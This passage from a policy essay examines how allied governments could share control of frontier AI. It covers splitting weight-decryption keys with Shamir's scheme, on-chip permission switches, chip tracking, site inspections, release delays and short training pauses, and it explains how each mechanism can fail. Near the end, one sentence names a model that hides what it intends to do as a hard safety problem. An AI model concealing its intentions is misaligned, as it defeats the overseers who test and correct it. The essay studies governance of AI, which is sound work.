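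Foreign sites protect allies against a complete American takeover, but they do not stop the United States from using its own half. If the project trained its models entirely in the American half, the allies' sites would have no direct effect on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but only with up to 10 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger. American rules can also apply to chips abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a temporary rule to limit foreign countries' access to advanced chips through data centers in other countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

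### Splitting the key

Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, so the United States could run the model on its half of the machines if it had the weights. MacAskill would therefore encrypt the weights, which means scrambling the file so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can read it. Each of the nine founders would hold part of the key, and six would have to agree to use it. The proposal names a suitable method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

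Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three countries should be able to rebuild it. A dealer draws a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 7, for example y = 7 + 3x, and gives each country one point on it: 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and see that it meets the axis at 7. One country alone can draw a line from its point to any number on the axis, so it learns nothing about the key.

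For six of nine, the dealer replaces the line with a curve:

y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key and the dealer picks the five a's at random. Each founder gets the value of y at its own x, from 1 to 9. Six founders have six equations for six unknowns, which have exactly one solution, so they recover k. Five founders have one equation too few. For every possible key there is exactly one curve through their five points, so every key remains as likely as before. (Real systems use arithmetic in which large numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, so the size of a share gives nothing away.)

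If four founders refuse, only five shares remain and nobody can unlock the weights. If three refuse, the other six can go ahead.

The arithmetic treats all founders alike, so six allies could unlock the weights without the United States. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave it out. Washington is unlikely to accept that, but the dealer could easily fix it by locking the weights with two keys, both needed to unlock them. The United States would hold one key, and the other would be split so that any five of the eight allies could rebuild it. The United States could then block decryption alone, and any four allies together could still block it.

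### How the split fails

The mathematics is sound, but it protects the weights only while they are encrypted. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls that computer can then copy them. If six founders agree to one use, they may therefore be unable to prevent later ones.

Some chips can decrypt data internally and hide it even from their owner. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, can do this. But Ansari reports that in 2025 the protection did not yet cover work spread over many chips, which large models require. Nvidia planned to add this coverage in its next generation of chips. Ansari thinks the technology still needs research before governments could rely on it to check one another.

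The company that trains the model has the weights before they are locked, and it saves copies during training in case a machine fails. A single forgotten or hidden copy defeats the split, and nobody can prove that no such copy exists. The project could also lose its own model if four founders lost their shares. Backups would reduce that danger but give thieves more to steal.

Even a perfect lock on one model has no effect on a different model trained elsewhere. MacAskill's draft treaty would ban members from training models with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approves. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Egan cites, two years later a company could match a model trained at that limit with an eighth of the calculations. The project would have to keep lowering the limit and then watch more and smaller sites.

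### Switches inside the chips

A switch built into the chips would be harder to get around than one on the wall. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving permission, because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building. Thousands of small circuits on each chip would each control an essential operation. Each circuit would send out a random number to be signed, and a valid signature would allow it to do a certain amount of work before stopping. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about half a percent of an H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the chip.

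Several governments could hold the signing key jointly, so the chips would stop unless enough governments kept signing. But each signature would have to last for days so that a broken connection did not shut down legitimate work. A refusal to sign would therefore also take days to have any effect. Petrie warns that a thief with the key could license any chip, and that someone who destroyed every copy of the key could disable all the chips for good.

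A partner could also abuse the switch in an unrelated dispute over fishing or tariffs. In June 2026, Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster. At that rate, each idle day would cost about $40 million. Requiring several governments to act together makes blackmail by one of them harder, but it leaves a single worried ally unable to stop the system alone.

No AI chip on sale has Petrie's circuits. Ansari says such off switches still need research and development, and calls joint government approval of training runs "speculative", with no prototype. The open problems include what happens when a government does not reply and who chooses the governments. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would therefore be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Ansari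 also expects many countries to reject any scheme that concentrates the power to disable chips remotely. Others have suggested sharing that power among several countries, but according to Ansari nobody has designed a way to do this in detail.

The tools now in use only locate chips. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips. The software lets customers prove to American export officials where their chips are, and it will become compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a successful demonstration on H100s of another method, which works out a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal.

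The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on chips. The American chip industry's association called its demands "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The draft does not require off switches and bans features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Foster had earlier planned rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. Those rules would have created an off switch that worked on chips in allied countries but that only Washington controlled.

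### Checking that nobody cheats

Inspectors can already check known data centers. Ansari rates site visits as usable today, and Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors can verify limits on frontier development. Within an allied program, the main obstacle would be persuading American companies to admit foreign inspectors.

Hidden sites are harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. One program for spotting data centers in satellite pictures found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones.

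Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state deliberately hiding its machines could run secret sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s could reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ calculations in about four months, though real training would take two or three times as long. A state training at that pace would be too slow to lead the field, but it could still break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would respond to a violation and how the United States and China would check each other.

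### Weaker forms

A fixed delay on releases would not need new chips. The members could agree that no model goes on sale until, say, 30 days after allied governments receive the test results. No ally could block the release, but each would have time to repair its own systems or object in public. The delay would help against a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can fix those. It would help much less against a model that teaches people to make biological weapons, because that danger would be the same after the delay ended.

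Belfield expects allies to get only notice and consultation, but thinks even this would improve decisions, because American officials would have to collect evidence and defend it to outsiders. A duty to consult is most useful when it specifies which documents the allies receive and how long before the decision, because otherwise a phone call an hour beforehand would satisfy it.

A right to publish dissent would make consultation harder to ignore. Some American agencies already have a procedure for employees who disagree. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the objection, and the employee can appeal. In an allied program, a government whose experts opposed a release could demand a written answer to their objection and publish both. It would have to leave out secrets but could still state its conclusion. Publication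 would give legislators and large customers a reason to ask questions, but it would not stop the release.

An ally doesn't need anyone's permission to refuse to host a project's machines, but the effect of refusing depends on its share of them. If the eight allies divided their half equally, each would have about 6 percent of the total. One refusal would stretch a 90-day training run that used every site to 96 days. If all eight refused, the run would take 180 days unless the United States found replacements, and it would start looking immediately.

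### Would a veto hand the lead to rivals?

The usual objection is that China would keep working while the allies argued. The strength of this objection depends on which decision the allies block. Holding back a finished model costs its makers revenue, but they can keep training the next one, so their technical lead need not shrink much. Keeping weights private protects the lead, because rivals cannot study them. Only a stop on training, or on using new models for research, directly gives rivals time to catch up.

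Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called in September 2026 for AI development to slow somewhat. Their proposals depend on companies slowing down together, and competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stand in the way. Allies who asked for a veto over training would face the same obstacles.

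A short pause agreed in advance is much easier to defend. Suppose any founder could stop a training run for three days, three founders together could stop it for two weeks, and stopping it for longer would take six of the nine. By Egan's figure, a rival could match the project's model with about 1 percent less computing power after three days, and 4 percent less after two weeks. If the best American models are about four months ahead of the best freely available ones, as Leicht estimated in June, two weeks would use up a little over a tenth of that lead. Each founder would need a limit of one stop per model, because even one three-day stop by each of the nine, taken in a row, would last almost a month.

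Two weeks is long enough to repeat a test, question the engineers or fix a faulty safeguard, but probably too short to solve a basic problem, such as a model that hides what it intends to do. Six founders would have to agree to a longer stop, which they would do more readily if China stopped too. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such an agreement with China could be even harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.
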